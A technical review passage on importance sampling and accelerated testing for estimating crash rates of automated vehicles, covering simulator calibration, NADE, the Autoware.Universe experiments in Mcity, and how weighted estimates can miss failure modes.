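In October 2026, Liu and colleagues described a method that starts from the causes of crashes. They simulate Mcity, the University of Michigan's test town, which has six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The 2025 version of their simulator moves vehicles with standard formulas for following other vehicles and changing lanes. Liu and colleagues took the settings from Waymo recordings and from an older American programme, the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study. Those formulas describe drivers who don't crash, so the researchers add mistakes. At every time step, each vehicle has a small probability of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. Depending on where this happens, the vehicle may cut in dangerously, run a red light or fail to give way at a roundabout.

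They then calibrate how often the mistakes happen. Each type of error i has a base probability pᵢ, which they multiply by a factor Iᵢ. The predicted frequency of crash type k is

R̂ₖ = Σ Aₖᵢ · Iᵢ, summed over the error types i,

where Aₖᵢ is the contribution of error i to crashes of type k. An optimiser picks the factors that bring the predicted frequencies as close as possible to the real ones, with each factor between 0.5 and 2. The researchers run the simulator with the new probabilities, measure the crashes again, and repeat. Liu and colleagues end up with 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records, and a mix of crash types close to that of Ann Arbor.

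The calculation assumes that doubling the frequency of an error doubles the number of crashes it causes. That is reasonable when one inattentive driver is enough to cause a crash, but when a crash requires two drivers to be inattentive at once, doubling the frequency of inattention quadruples the number of crashes. Liu and colleagues accept that the assumption holds only for small changes, so they limit the factors and repeat the process. They check each round with a new simulation, so where crashes are not proportional to errors, the calibration mostly just takes longer.

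A more serious problem is that many wrong simulators could produce the right number of crashes. Suppose that real drivers run a certain red light once in 100,000 chances, and that the other driver avoids the collision 90% of the time. This gives one crash per million chances. If the simulated drivers avoid only 50% of the collisions, the calibration will compensate by making red-light running five times rarer. The crash rate between human drivers will then be correct, but an automated car in this simulator will meet only a fifth as many red-light runners as it would on the road, so its crash rate will probably be too low.

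Comparing near misses would reveal the mistake, because in this example real traffic has nine avoided collisions for every crash, while the simulator has only one. Yan and colleagues made this kind of comparison at their roundabout. For Mcity, the published checks cover the crash rate and the mix of crashes. Liu and colleagues write that they have no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights.

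### How much a fitting error matters

The severity example shows how sensitive a crash rate can be to p(x). If the true mean is 1.1 instead of 1, the probability of exceeding severity 14 and crashing is e^(−14/1.1) instead of e^(−14), about 3.6 times as high. If the true mean is 0.9, the probability is about a fifth of e^(−14). For small errors, the percentage error in the crash rate is about 14 times the percentage error in the mean.

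With enough recordings, the mean itself is easy to estimate accurately. Its relative error after n recorded cut-ins is 1/√n, so the relative error in the crash rate is about 14/√n. Reducing that error to 10% takes about 20,000 cut-ins. With the 173,692 that Huang and colleagues used, the error would be about 3%.

The 3% assumes that severity follows an exponential distribution up to 14, and the recordings are barely enough to test this. Among 173,692 cut-ins from that distribution, about eight would exceed severity 10, and the chance of any exceeding 14 is only 13%. The estimated crash rate therefore depends on extrapolating beyond the data. Suppose that one cut-in in 100,000 comes from a driver who isn't looking, and that these cut-ins have a mean severity of 5. The recordings would contain one or two of them, which would be hard to spot among more than a thousand ordinary cut-ins of severity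 5 or higher. Such cut-ins would hardly change the fitted mean but would raise the true crash rate by 73%.

Zhao and colleagues' car-following model could go wrong in the same way. Under a normal distribution, a deviation of six standard deviations happens about once in a billion steps, or once in three years of nonstop driving at ten steps per second. Real drivers may well brake that abruptly more often. The researchers also smoothed the accelerations over 16 readings and used a fitting method that gives outliers less influence. Both choices help describe typical driving, but the outliers may include the emergency braking that causes crashes.

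Crashes are scarce even in recordings made to study them. *An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022) uses all 68 crashes in the 100-Car data, along with 760 near-crashes. By the formula for direct counting, an overall crash rate based on 68 crashes has a relative error of about 12%. Dividing the crashes by type, road and speed will leave only a few in most groups.

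Testers can account for some of this by refitting p(x) to many random resamples of the recordings and recomputing the crash rate each time to see how much it varies. This doesn't require new driving tests, because q(x) and the outcomes stay the same and only the weights change. With 1,000 recorded cut-ins, the 95% range for the mean runs from about 0.94 to 1.06, and the crash rate could be from 0.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

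The estimated crash rates are also too high on average, because overestimating the mean severity raises the rate by more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. For an exponential distribution, replacing e^(−14/m) with (1 − 14/(nm))^(n−1) removes this bias exactly, where m is the average of the n recorded severities. If m is 1, this correction lowers the estimate by 8% for 1,000 recordings and by about 60% for 100.

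Neither correction helps if the curve has the wrong shape. A tester can fit several kinds of curve and report the range of crash rates they give, but the data may not show which curve is right.

### Other places and other drivers

A p(x) from one place can be badly wrong for another. The crash rate at Yan and colleagues' roundabout works out at about 195 per million miles, about 65 times the Michigan figure that Liu and colleagues use. That Michigan figure is also an odd target for Mcity, whose roads are mostly junctions and roundabouts. Yan and colleagues built a second simulator for a roundabout in Aachen, Germany, using German recordings, and checked only ordinary driving. This shows that the method can work in two countries, but not that a model from one would suit the other.

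The remedy is to record traffic wherever the car will operate. If the new place has the same kinds of situations in different proportions, the tester can reuse the old tests with new weights, although the estimate may become less precise. If the road layouts or driving customs are different, the tester needs new tests.

Other drivers may also treat an automated car differently from a human-driven one, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. An NDE covers part of this, because if the automated car leaves a long gap, the simulated drivers respond as real drivers do to a long gap. But some drivers may cut in because they recognise a robotaxi and expect it to brake. Estimating how common this is requires recordings made around automated cars already on the road, since recordings of human-driven cars don't include this behaviour.

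### Events missing from the data

If a type of event never occurs in the traffic model, its p(x) is zero, and so is its weight. Crashes involving it then add nothing to the estimated rate, however often testers provoke it.

*Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) tested the same simulated car in two environments, running it 5 million times, or about 1.2 million miles, in each. In SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, the car never crashed, because the other vehicles are designed not to have accidents and never did anything dangerous enough to cause one. In an environment built from driving data, it crashed 276 times.

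Recordings of real driving also miss rare events. By the rule of three, an event that never appears in 2 million miles of driving could still happen up to 1.5 times per million miles. If it happened that often and an automated car crashed every time, the event alone would give the car half the human crash rate of 3 per million miles.

Crash databases can fill some of these gaps, because police reports cover far more driving than any fleet of instrumented cars. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from 1,000 recorded urban scenes. The system picks a type of conflict that suits each scene, guided by American statistics on how common each type of crash is. It then finds a similar reconstructed crash and steers the simulated vehicles to follow its pattern. Across sixteen crash types, the resulting mix was closer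 to the real mix than those produced by the other methods tested.

A realistic mix of crashes omits the times when drivers met the same danger and avoided it, so it isn't yet an exposure model. The tester also needs the total number of crashes and the miles driven, which Yan et al. and Liu et al. use in their calibrations.

Databases of human crashes also leave out situations that people handle easily and automated cars don't. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding in which over 90% of automated cars' crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the driving software Autoware.Universe sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout after another vehicle edged slightly into its path. Human drivers routinely handle this kind of intrusion without crashing, so its frequency has to come from recordings of ordinary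 traffic.

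## The driving methods and what they measured

Once researchers have a model of ordinary traffic, they can run tests in a distorted version of it. The first methods distorted a single manoeuvre lasting a few seconds. Later methods distort whole stretches of traffic, which is harder because the importance weights for successive moments are multiplied together.

### One manoeuvre at a time

In accelerated evaluation, developed at the University of Michigan, Zhao and colleagues fit a probability model to recordings of human drivers, change the model so that dangerous behaviour becomes more common, test the car against the changed model, and weight the results to recover the natural frequencies. They estimate the rates of crashes, injuries and conflicts, where a conflict is the car coming within 30 feet of the vehicle ahead.

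Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2016) used this approach for cut-ins. They changed the fitted distributions so that risky cut-ins came up more often. In an earlier study they had chosen the amount of distortion by hand, but here they used the cross-entropy method to find it. They report an acceleration factor of 2,000 to 20,000, and estimate that 1,000 miles of accelerated driving contain the challenging situations that would take 2 to 20 million miles to encounter on the road.

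Following another car is harder to handle, because the driver in front makes a new choice at every time step. At each step of the accelerated tests, Zhao and colleagues shift the centre of the bell curve for the front car's next acceleration and leave the width alone. If the shift is δ standard deviations, and the acceleration drawn lies z standard deviations from the natural centre, the weight for that step is

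p/q = e^(−δz + δ²/2).

A test's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose the testers shift the curve by half a standard deviation towards harder braking for 50 steps, or five seconds. In a typical test z also averages about a half, so each step multiplies the weight by roughly 0.88. A crash at the end counts as about 1/500 of a crash.

Zhao and colleagues choose the shifts by working out a sequence of accelerations that would bring the two cars together, then moving the bell curves to make that sequence as likely as possible. The calculation uses the tested car's equations, which is practical only because that car is very simple. Its controller sets the driving force based on how far the gap is from its target and how fast the gap is changing. The road is flat, there is no wind, and every test starts with the gap on target. For this car, they report that accelerated testing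 takes between 1/300 and 1/100,000 of the time that natural testing would.

The car in the lane-change study was also simulated and had a system for avoiding frontal collisions. Neither study tested the software of a real automated vehicle.

An acceleration factor is how many times more driving a simulation needs with the natural traffic model than with the distorted one to reach the same precision. Both simulations contain the same simulated car, and any mistake in the natural traffic model affects both equally. A factor of 100,000 therefore reduces the simulated driving needed to estimate the crash rate, but doesn't make the estimate more accurate for real roads.

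The acceleration factor also depends heavily on how rare the event is. In the earlier cut-in example, where the car crashed above severity 14, about 1,900 weighted tests replaced 120 million natural ones, a factor of more than 60,000. If the car crashed above severity 7 instead, direct counting would need about 110,000 tests and a proposal with mean 7 would need about 930, a factor of only about 120. The method is the same and works just as well in both cases. We can't rank methods by their acceleration factors unless they estimate the probability of the same event for the same car.

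O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested a complete driving system, in which neural networks interpret sensor data and control the car. They again used adaptive importance sampling, this time to estimate the probability of an accident in simulated highway traffic. Their method was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary simulation. They also report that, with P processors, it was 10P to 300P times faster than real-world testing, but that figure includes the gain from using simulation at all. The factor of 2 to 20 is therefore the one comparable to Zhao and colleagues' factors. It is much smaller, although the events may have been less rare. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) later used a similar framework to test OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driving system.

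### Why the weights get out of hand in long episodes

A cut-in lasts a few seconds, but a car on the road must respond to a long series of moves by many drivers. The product of the ratios p/q for all the altered moves can be extremely noisy even if each ratio is usually close to 1.

Suppose that at every time step the testers raise the probability of some rare move, such as a swerve by a nearby car, from one in a million to 1 in 11. If the move doesn't happen, the weight for that step is almost exactly 1 ÷ (10/11), which is 1.1. If it does happen, the weight is 11 in a million. The average weight is 1, as it should be. The average squared weight, called the second moment, is 10/11 × 1.1², or 1.1, and the higher it is, the noisier the estimate.

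If the steps are independent, their second moments multiply. At 1.1 per altered step, three altered steps give 1.1³, or about 1.33, and 200 altered steps (20 seconds of driving at ten steps per second) give 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million.

These swerves can greatly increase the number of tests needed to estimate a crash rate, even if they have no influence on whether the car crashes. In the cut-in example, estimating the rate with a 10% error takes about 1,900 tests without the swerves and about 2,500 with three altered steps, which is still far fewer than direct counting needs. With 200 altered steps, it takes about 375 billion tests, roughly 3,000 times as many as direct counting.

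In this example, nearly all real crashes involve one dangerous move in otherwise normal traffic, but the tests hardly ever contain a crash like that. A test with 200 altered steps has 18 swerves on average. Only about one test in 190 million has no swerves, and those few tests carry nearly all the weight. Someone who runs a million tests will see many crashes, but almost certainly all of them will have weights close to zero, so the estimated crash rate will be close to zero too.

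Altering moves that help cause the crash doesn't add this noise. Zhao and colleagues could shift every step of the front car's driving because each bit of extra braking closes the gap. But in busy traffic, most drivers' moves are irrelevant to any particular crash, and altering all of them makes the estimate useless.

### Changing one driver at a few moments

In 2021, Feng and colleagues addressed this problem with the naturalistic and adversarial driving environment (NADE), a simulator in which nearly all vehicles behave naturally nearly all the time. At selected moments, the simulator makes one vehicle much more likely than a real driver to do something dangerous. One vehicle is usually enough, because most crashes involve few vehicles. Feng and colleagues point out that crashes with one or two vehicles accounted for 91.5% of American road deaths in 2018.

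The simulator repeats the following steps for every second of driving:

1. For each vehicle near the tested car, look up the natural probability of each of its 33 possible moves (a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations).
2. For each move, estimate the probability that it would lead to a crash with the tested car.
3. Multiply the two probabilities. Feng and colleagues call the result the criticality of the move. Add up the criticalities of each vehicle's moves.
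4. If at least one vehicle has a total above a threshold, pick the vehicle with the highest total. Draw its move from a mixture of its natural distribution and a distribution proportional to criticality. All the other vehicles keep their natural behaviour.
5. Multiply the weight of the test by p/q for the altered move.

Suppose the driver in the next lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in during the next second, and a cut-in would lead to a crash one time in five. The same driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of braking hard, which would lead to a crash one time in a thousand. The criticality is 20 in a million for the cut-in and one in a million for the braking. If every other move is harmless, the cut-in accounts for 95% of the total criticality. With a mixture that is half natural, the cut-in happens 48% of the time and gets a weight of about 1/4,800. Hard braking happens 2.4% of the time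 and gets a weight of about 1/24. The harmless moves happen half as often as in real traffic and get a weight of 2.

This is a defensive mixture, so no single altered move can more than double the weight when the natural share is one half. The weight is also a product over very few altered moves. For one test car, Feng and colleagues counted about 381 moves by nearby vehicles per mile and altered 6.5 of them. For the other, they altered 5.4 of 351. Each test covers 400 metres, so a typical test contains only one or two altered moves.

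The second step is difficult because the probability of a crash depends on how the tested car will react, and its software may be a black box. Feng and colleagues use a stand-in, a simple car that follows standard formulas for keeping its distance and changing lanes. For situations in which one car follows another, learning the crash probabilities by reinforcement learning took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. The researchers combine these results to approximate more complicated situations. A poor stand-in makes the simulator alter the wrong moves, which increases the number of tests needed but doesn't bias the estimate.

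Feng and colleagues tested the method on two simulated cars. One was built from the same standard formulas as the stand-in, so the stand-in was certain to predict its behaviour fairly well. The other had learned to drive by reinforcement learning, which made it a harder test. In natural traffic, the formula-based car crashed about once every 513,000 miles and the trained car once every 1.54 million miles. The researchers estimated that human drivers crash once every 479,000 miles on highways.

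For the trained car, 4.6% of the altered tests ended in a crash, compared with about 1.6 in 10 million natural tests. After weighting, the rates for each of five crash types agreed with those from natural traffic, within the precision of the experiment. Using altered tests reduced the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% by a factor of about 500 for the formula-based car and about 6,000 for the trained one. The reduction was larger for the trained car because it is safer, so estimating its crash rate from natural tests takes more of them.

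These acceleration factors are uncertain, although the reduction in tests is large in every case. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times at each of three settings of the natural share, the trained car needed between 2,300 and 9,400 tests on average, compared with 23,200 in the main result. The acceleration for that car could therefore be as low as 6,000 or as high as 62,000. For the formula-based car, the lowest average acceleration in the repeats was about 240, compared with 500 in the main result.

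On a cluster with 500 processor cores, testing the trained car took about 65 hours in natural traffic and between 4 and 17 seconds in the altered traffic.

### Learning when to interfere

Feng and colleagues designed NADE's rule for altering moves themselves. In their 2023 study, they instead trained a neural network to decide when a vehicle should make a dangerous move and with what probability. They aimed to find the proposal q with the lowest variance, and they derived the network's reward directly from the variance formula.

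During training, the tests come from a fixed distribution b, while the network adjusts a different distribution, q. The reward for each test is

−F(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · [p(x)/b(x)],

so a test without a crash scores zero and a test with a crash scores a negative number. The average of the reward over many tests, apart from the minus sign, is

Σ b(x) · F(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · [p(x)/b(x)] = Σ p(x)² · F(x)/q(x).

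The right-hand side is the sum in the variance of the weighted estimate, so a network that maximises the average reward minimises the variance of the estimated crash rate. It can't do so by simply making crashes more frequent, because a crash that is common in real traffic but rare under q brings a large penalty.

With b fixed, the finished environment gave the same crash rate as natural traffic. Feng and colleagues also tried the usual alternative, which draws tests from the network's current distribution as it trains. That environment underestimated the crash rate, even though the rise in crashes during training had looked like progress.

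Ordinary reinforcement learning fails on this problem for another reason. Almost every moment of driving is harmless, so almost all the training data contain nothing about crashes, and random variation from the harmless moments obscures the few useful ones. The researchers' method, dense deep reinforcement learning, removes the harmless moments from the record of each test and joins up the critical ones, so the network learns only from those. A moment counts as critical if some vehicle could cause a crash with the tested car within a short time, such as one second.

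Feng and colleagues first compared the two kinds of learning on a simpler task. A network controlled the eight vehicles closest to the tested car and received 20 points for every crash it caused, regardless of how natural the crash was. Removing the harmless moments discarded 80.5% of the episodes completely and 99.3% of all time steps. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical network trained on all the data learned nothing.

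They then trained the full testing environment for highways with two or three lanes and for trips of up to 25 kilometres, roughly an average American commute. A roundabout in Germany served as a test of dense urban traffic. The table gives the number of tests needed for a margin of 30% either way in both of Feng and colleagues' studies:

| Simulated test | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in altered traffic | Acceleration |
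|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, formula-based car (2021) | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 |
| Highway, trained car (2021) | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 |
| Two-lane highway (2023) | 190 million | 91,000 | about 2,100 |
| German roundabout (2023) | 8.91 million | 3,760 | about 2,370 |

Feng and colleagues trained an environment against one simulated car, then used it to test a second one on the two-lane highway without retraining anything. The estimate was still accurate and about 1,000 times faster to obtain.

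The researchers in the 2023 study also checked the weights thoroughly. They ran 234 million tests in natural traffic and 3.15 million in altered traffic, then compared much more than the total crash rate. The results agreed on the mix of crash types, the speed difference at impact, and three measures of near misses: the distance between vehicles, the time to collision, and the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. Direct counting gives the right answer for a simulator if enough tests are run, so this agreement is good evidence that the weighting is correct. Such a check is possible only with simulated cars that can be run hundreds of millions of times.

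### A real car in simulated traffic

Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a 4-kilometre highway track at the American Center for Mobility in Michigan and on the streets of Mcity. No other vehicles were on the track. A simulator generated the surrounding traffic and kept it synchronised with the car's position, so the software reacted to virtual vehicles as though they were real. The Lincoln's collisions with them put nobody in danger and caused no damage.

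Reducing the amount of testing is essential on a real track, because a simulated car can repeat a 400-metre test thousands of times in a few seconds, but a real one has to drive the distance. Feng and colleagues report that altering the traffic reduced the required testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 across their simulations and track experiments. The track experiments show that the method can work with real steering and brakes, but the behaviour of the other drivers still comes entirely from the traffic model.

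### Autoware.Universe

In the most complete application so far, Liu and colleagues ran two tests of Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in a simulated Mcity. One resembles a human driving test, with a pass or fail in each of 14 scenarios. The other estimates a crash rate.

The scenarios in the driving test include cut-ins, left turns across traffic, roundabouts and pedestrians. For the cut-ins, Liu and colleagues took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and worked out how hard the automated car would have to brake in each possible situation. They left out situations that required hardly any braking or made a crash unavoidable. They chose test cases from the rest, taking more from the more dangerous situations. The software drives each case three times and fails the scenario if it crashes once.

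In the results that Liu and colleagues published in May 2025, Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. (The number is eight in the introduction but six in the abstract and detailed results.) It also passed six in the October 2026 version of the paper, but not the same six. It now passes the cut-in scenario, where it had failed 14 of 46 cases, and the one where a vehicle drifts over from a lane in the same direction. It now fails at turning left across oncoming traffic and at merging into a roundabout, both of which it had passed. Liu and colleagues also changed the number of cases in several scenarios. For left turns across traffic, they raised it from 53 to 91, and the software crashed in 2.6% of the runs.

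The change shows how much a pass or fail can depend on the choice of cases, since one crash in hundreds of runs fails a scenario. The worst failures are hard to attribute to chance. Autoware.Universe hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs, and it crashed in 71% of runs when an oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane. It passed the scenario with pedestrians on a crosswalk in both versions.

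None of these percentages is a crash rate. The test cases are deliberately difficult, and Liu and colleagues state that they don't use importance sampling in this part of the assessment. They aim to certify that a car which passes every case would also avoid a crash in the situations between them. To do this, they assume that passing one case guarantees passing all sufficiently similar ones, and they use a narrower definition of "similar" for harder cases. The software fault in the earlier cut-in example would violate this assumption, because it made the car crash in a narrow band of mild cut-ins.

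To measure the crash rate, Autoware.Universe drove laps of a route through Mcity, with surrounding traffic from the open-source simulator TeraSim. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the simulator produces dangerous behaviour by having drivers make mistakes. Each kind of mistake has a condition that makes it possible, a resulting behaviour and a probability. For example, when a vehicle is within 20 metres of one ahead that is at least 5 metres per second slower, its simulated driver may fail to react and run into it. TeraSim sends the positions of all the vehicles to a second simulator that handles the physics, and Autoware.Universe returns steering, braking and acceleration commands.

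Liu and colleagues raised the probabilities of dangerous moves much as in NADE. They picked the most critical vehicle at each moment and multiplied the probability of each predicted type of collision by 3,000, up to a maximum of 0.1 at intersections and 0.01 elsewhere. If a driver at an intersection has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a mistake that would lead to a collision, multiplying by 3,000 would give 0.3, so the cap reduces it to 0.1. The mistake is then 1,000 times as common as in real traffic, and a resulting crash gets a weight of 1/1,000. If the mistake doesn't happen, the weight is multiplied by 1.11. The caps also balance the mix of crashes. Most real crashes happen at intersections and fewer than 10% at roundabouts, and Liu and colleagues found that treating all locations alike would make the overall estimate slower to settle.

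The estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate, comes from about 3,500 laps. The October 2026 version gives the same crash rate, number of laps and computing time as the 2025 version, so it presumably reports the same experiment. Only the results of the driving test have changed.

The crash rate doesn't reflect errors in recognising other vehicles, because Liu and colleagues gave the software the exact positions of surrounding vehicles instead of making it detect them from camera images or other sensor data. A complete system would make such errors, which could add crashes. The route had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour, and the tests assumed daylight and good weather. The researchers also excluded laps on which the simulation or the software behaved abnormally, for example by getting stuck. Some of those laps may have been unsafe even without a crash, for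 instance if the car stopped for no reason in the middle of a roundabout.

The tests took about 936 hours on cloud servers, each with 36 processor cores. Feng and colleagues ran 141 million short tests of their trained car in 65 hours on their cluster. Real driving software runs far more slowly than the simple simulated cars of the earlier studies, so accelerated testing matters more for it.

Autoware.Universe crashes so often that counting its crashes directly would also have been possible. The 33,000 miles needed for a 10% error would take about 1,700 hours at 20 miles per hour, whereas a car as safe as a human driver would need about 190 years at that speed. The Autoware result shows that the whole procedure can run with real driving software, but not yet that it can measure a very low crash rate for software that complex.

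The laps also revealed faults that the developers could act on. The software got stuck in the small roundabout only when another vehicle was in a particular position, so a short list of standard scenarios could easily have missed the problem. Liu and colleagues reported it, and the Autoware developers fixed it. When Autoware.Universe had the right of way, it didn't slow down for aggressive drivers who were obviously not going to stop, which led to several crashes. It also stopped in the middle of an intersection on a green light because it predicted that a car on the cross street would run a red light. Its prediction module didn't take traffic lights into account, a limitation already noted in the manual.

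Liu and colleagues repeated some of the tests on the real Mcity track. A Lincoln MKZ running Autoware.Universe drove among virtual vehicles and crashed in various ways, much as in the simulation. In one crash, it had a green light and braked for a virtual car running a red light, but not enough to avoid a collision. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 passed all ten of its cases, in which either a robotic dummy car turned left in front of it or a dummy child crossed the road. Ten passes in two scenarios are far too few to estimate a crash rate, and Liu and colleagues present them only as showing that the test works with a commercial car.

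### A weighted sample of recorded driving

Researchers at Virginia Tech started from recorded situations instead of using a simulator to generate new ones. According to Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles*, they drew about 300,000 short segments, covering some 31,000 miles, from a database of 33 million miles of human driving. They weighted dangerous situations differently from everyday driving so that the sample contained enough of both and still represented the average driver. They then reduced the sample to a small set of test cases and published the method in *Nature Communications*.

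Virginia Tech's method compares an automated car's performance with the human average across a representative set of situations. Virginia Tech reports no crash rate for any automated car, so the study can't be compared with the Autoware result. The method does address a weakness of comparisons based on mileage, because Feng Guo, one of the researchers, points out that companies choose relatively safe areas for their first robotaxi services. A fair comparison would put the automated car in the situations that ordinary drivers face.

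## How a reweighted crash rate can be wrong

An unbiased estimate of a crash rate is right only on average over many repetitions of the experiment. Testers usually run it once, and a single run can give far too low an estimate with no sign that anything is wrong.

### A failure that the tests never reach

In the cut-in example, the car crashes above severity 14, and about 1,900 weighted tests give the crash rate with a 10% error. Suppose the car has a second weakness that the testers didn't think of. In five cut-ins per million, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van at the same moment, and the car always hits the pedestrian, however mild the cut-in. The simulator produces these pedestrians at their natural frequency and distorts the severity only in the other tests, so a crash with a pedestrian has a weight of 1.

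The expected number of pedestrians in 1,900 tests is about 0.01. In 99 experiments out of 100, the testers see none and report 8.3 crashes per ten million cut-ins, with a relative error of 10%. The true rate is 58 per ten million, seven times the reported rate. The testers' figure is correct for crashes above severity 14, but they cannot tell from the sample that any other crashes occur.

In the remaining experiment, a pedestrian appears, and the resulting crash adds 1/1,900 to the estimate, making it about 90 times too high. The many low estimates and the few very high ones average out to exactly the true rate, but that doesn't make any single estimate accurate.

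Estimating the true rate to within 10% would take about 15 million tests with this proposal, nearly as many as the 17 million for direct counting. If the testers knew about the pedestrian and included a pedestrian in a tenth of the tests, they would need only about 700, so almost all of the saving comes from knowing where the failures are.

The testers can still set an upper limit on the rate of failures they haven't thought of, provided that the situations that cause them keep their natural frequency in the tests. By the rule of three, seeing none in 1,900 tests means that such failures happen in at most 1.6 of every thousand cut-ins, with 95% confidence. That limit is about 1,900 times the crash rate they reported, and lowering it to the reported rate would take 3.6 million tests without such a failure.

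### Underestimates that look precise

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can happen to any tester who builds a proposal around only some of the failures. In its example, the situation is a single number X from a standard bell curve. The system fails if X is at least γ or at most −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3. The tester has found only the failures on the positive side and draws from a bell curve centred on γ.

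If γ = 4 and k = 3/4, the system fails above 4 and below −3. Failures below −3 are about 43 times as common as those above 4. But the tester's bell curve is centred on 4, so it produces a number below −3 only about once in 800 billion draws. After about 450 tests, the tester calculates a relative error of 10%, but the estimate is only about 1/44 of the true probability.

Arief and colleagues show that the problem gets worse as failures become rarer. The true relative error grows exponentially with γ, but the relative error the tester computes from the sample very probably grows much more slowly, so the method appears to work well.

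They also ran an experiment with two variables and two failure regions, where they could calculate the right answer. At one setting the probability of failure was 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. As in Owen's example, the cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one of the regions. Its estimate was about 50% too low, yet its reported relative error was mostly under 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method did well with a mixture of two bell curves, but a tester with a real car wouldn't know to use two.

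A mixture doesn't always help. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a problem with three failure regions where an adaptive mixture missed the third and gave a biased estimate. The paper suggests using a proposal distribution with heavier tails, which draws extreme situations more often. This makes the tests more likely to reach a region that nobody has found, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

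Searches of commercial driving software can also converge on one kind of failure. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a self-driving truck's planner, the software that decides where the truck goes, by adding errors to the perceived position of a nearby vehicle. Ordinary random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of runs, but they all followed a similar pattern. A second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far, caused collisions in only about 3% of runs, but they were more varied, and the errors that caused them were much more probable. A tester who based a proposal on the collisions from adaptive stress testing could easily miss the more probable ones found by the second method.

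### An upper bound instead of an estimate

If a tester can't be sure of finding every failure region, it may be better to aim for a figure that errs on the high side. Arief and colleagues do this with what they call a relaxed efficiency certificate. An ordinary efficiency certificate guarantees that the estimate is probably close to μ in both directions, using a number of tests that grows only slowly as failures become rarer. The relaxed version limits only the risk of underestimating:

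P(μ̂ < (1 − ε) · μ) ≤ δ.

For example, with ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of falling more than 10% below the true rate. The estimate may also be well above the true rate.

The guarantee assumes that the failure region is orthogonally monotone, meaning that if the car fails in one situation, it also fails in every situation that is at least as extreme in every variable. For example, if the car crashes when another car cuts in 10 metres ahead at a closing speed of 5 metres per second, it must also crash at 8 metres and 6 metres per second. Under the same assumption, if the car is safe in one test, it is also safe in every situation that is milder in every variable.

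The procedure has two stages:

1. Run a batch of tests with any method that finds failures, and mark off everything that the safe tests prove to be safe. Train a neural network to separate failures from safe situations, then make it stricter until everything it classes as safe lies within the proven area.
2. Treat everything else as a failure and estimate its natural probability by importance sampling. An optimiser finds the most probable point in each part of this enlarged region, and the proposal is a mixture of bell curves centred on those points.

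The enlarged region contains all the true failures, so its probability can't be lower than the true crash rate. The second stage doesn't run the driving software, because the network classifies every draw. The tester could skip the network and use the proven area directly, but its boundary is so jagged that this version needed 5,644 bell curves in a driving experiment, compared with 42 with the network.

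In that experiment, a simulated car followed another for 60 seconds while the driver in front changed acceleration at random every four seconds. Arief and colleagues report that 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds, would be enough to compute a bound with a relative error of 1% and check whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million, compared with 3.7 months for direct simulation. The 1% is the error in estimating the bound, which may itself differ from the true crash rate by more than 1%.

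In the two-variable experiment, the bounds always contained the true probability. In the driving experiment, nobody knew the true probability, and the researchers say only that the task is close to satisfying their assumption, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. The guarantee also requires the random inputs to follow bell curves. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) sets out the theory for a wider class of distributions, but their extreme values must still become rare quickly.

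Monotonicity is a strong assumption for complicated software. The software fault in the earlier example, which made the car crash at severities between 5.0 and 5.1, would violate it. A single safe test at severity 13 would then wrongly imply that the car was safe throughout that range, and the upper bound would be hundreds of times too low. The certificate also doesn't account for the pedestrian if the testers never included pedestrians as a variable.

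### Why the usual checks miss it

Testers often check a weighted sample with the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which is roughly the number of equally weighted tests that would be as informative. It is low if a few tests have most of the weight, as in Owen's software project. In the cut-in example it is about 260 out of 1,900. But the formula contains only the weights, so it gives 260 whether or not the car runs over pedestrians. Computed from the weights of the crashes alone, it comes to about 100, which is just the 10% relative error in another form.

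*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) shows that ESS can be high even when a sample misses most of the distribution. The paper is about sampling from complicated distributions in general, not driving tests. Its test distribution had eight separate clusters, and one program reproduced a single cluster perfectly and ignored the rest. The program's ESS was 0.99 as a share of the sample, almost the maximum, although it missed 87% of the probability. ESS was high because it depends on how equal the weights are, and every draw within that cluster had nearly the same weight. Neural networks that had learned to cover two of the eight clusters had an ESS between 0.91 and 0.97 and missed 78% to 87% of the probability.

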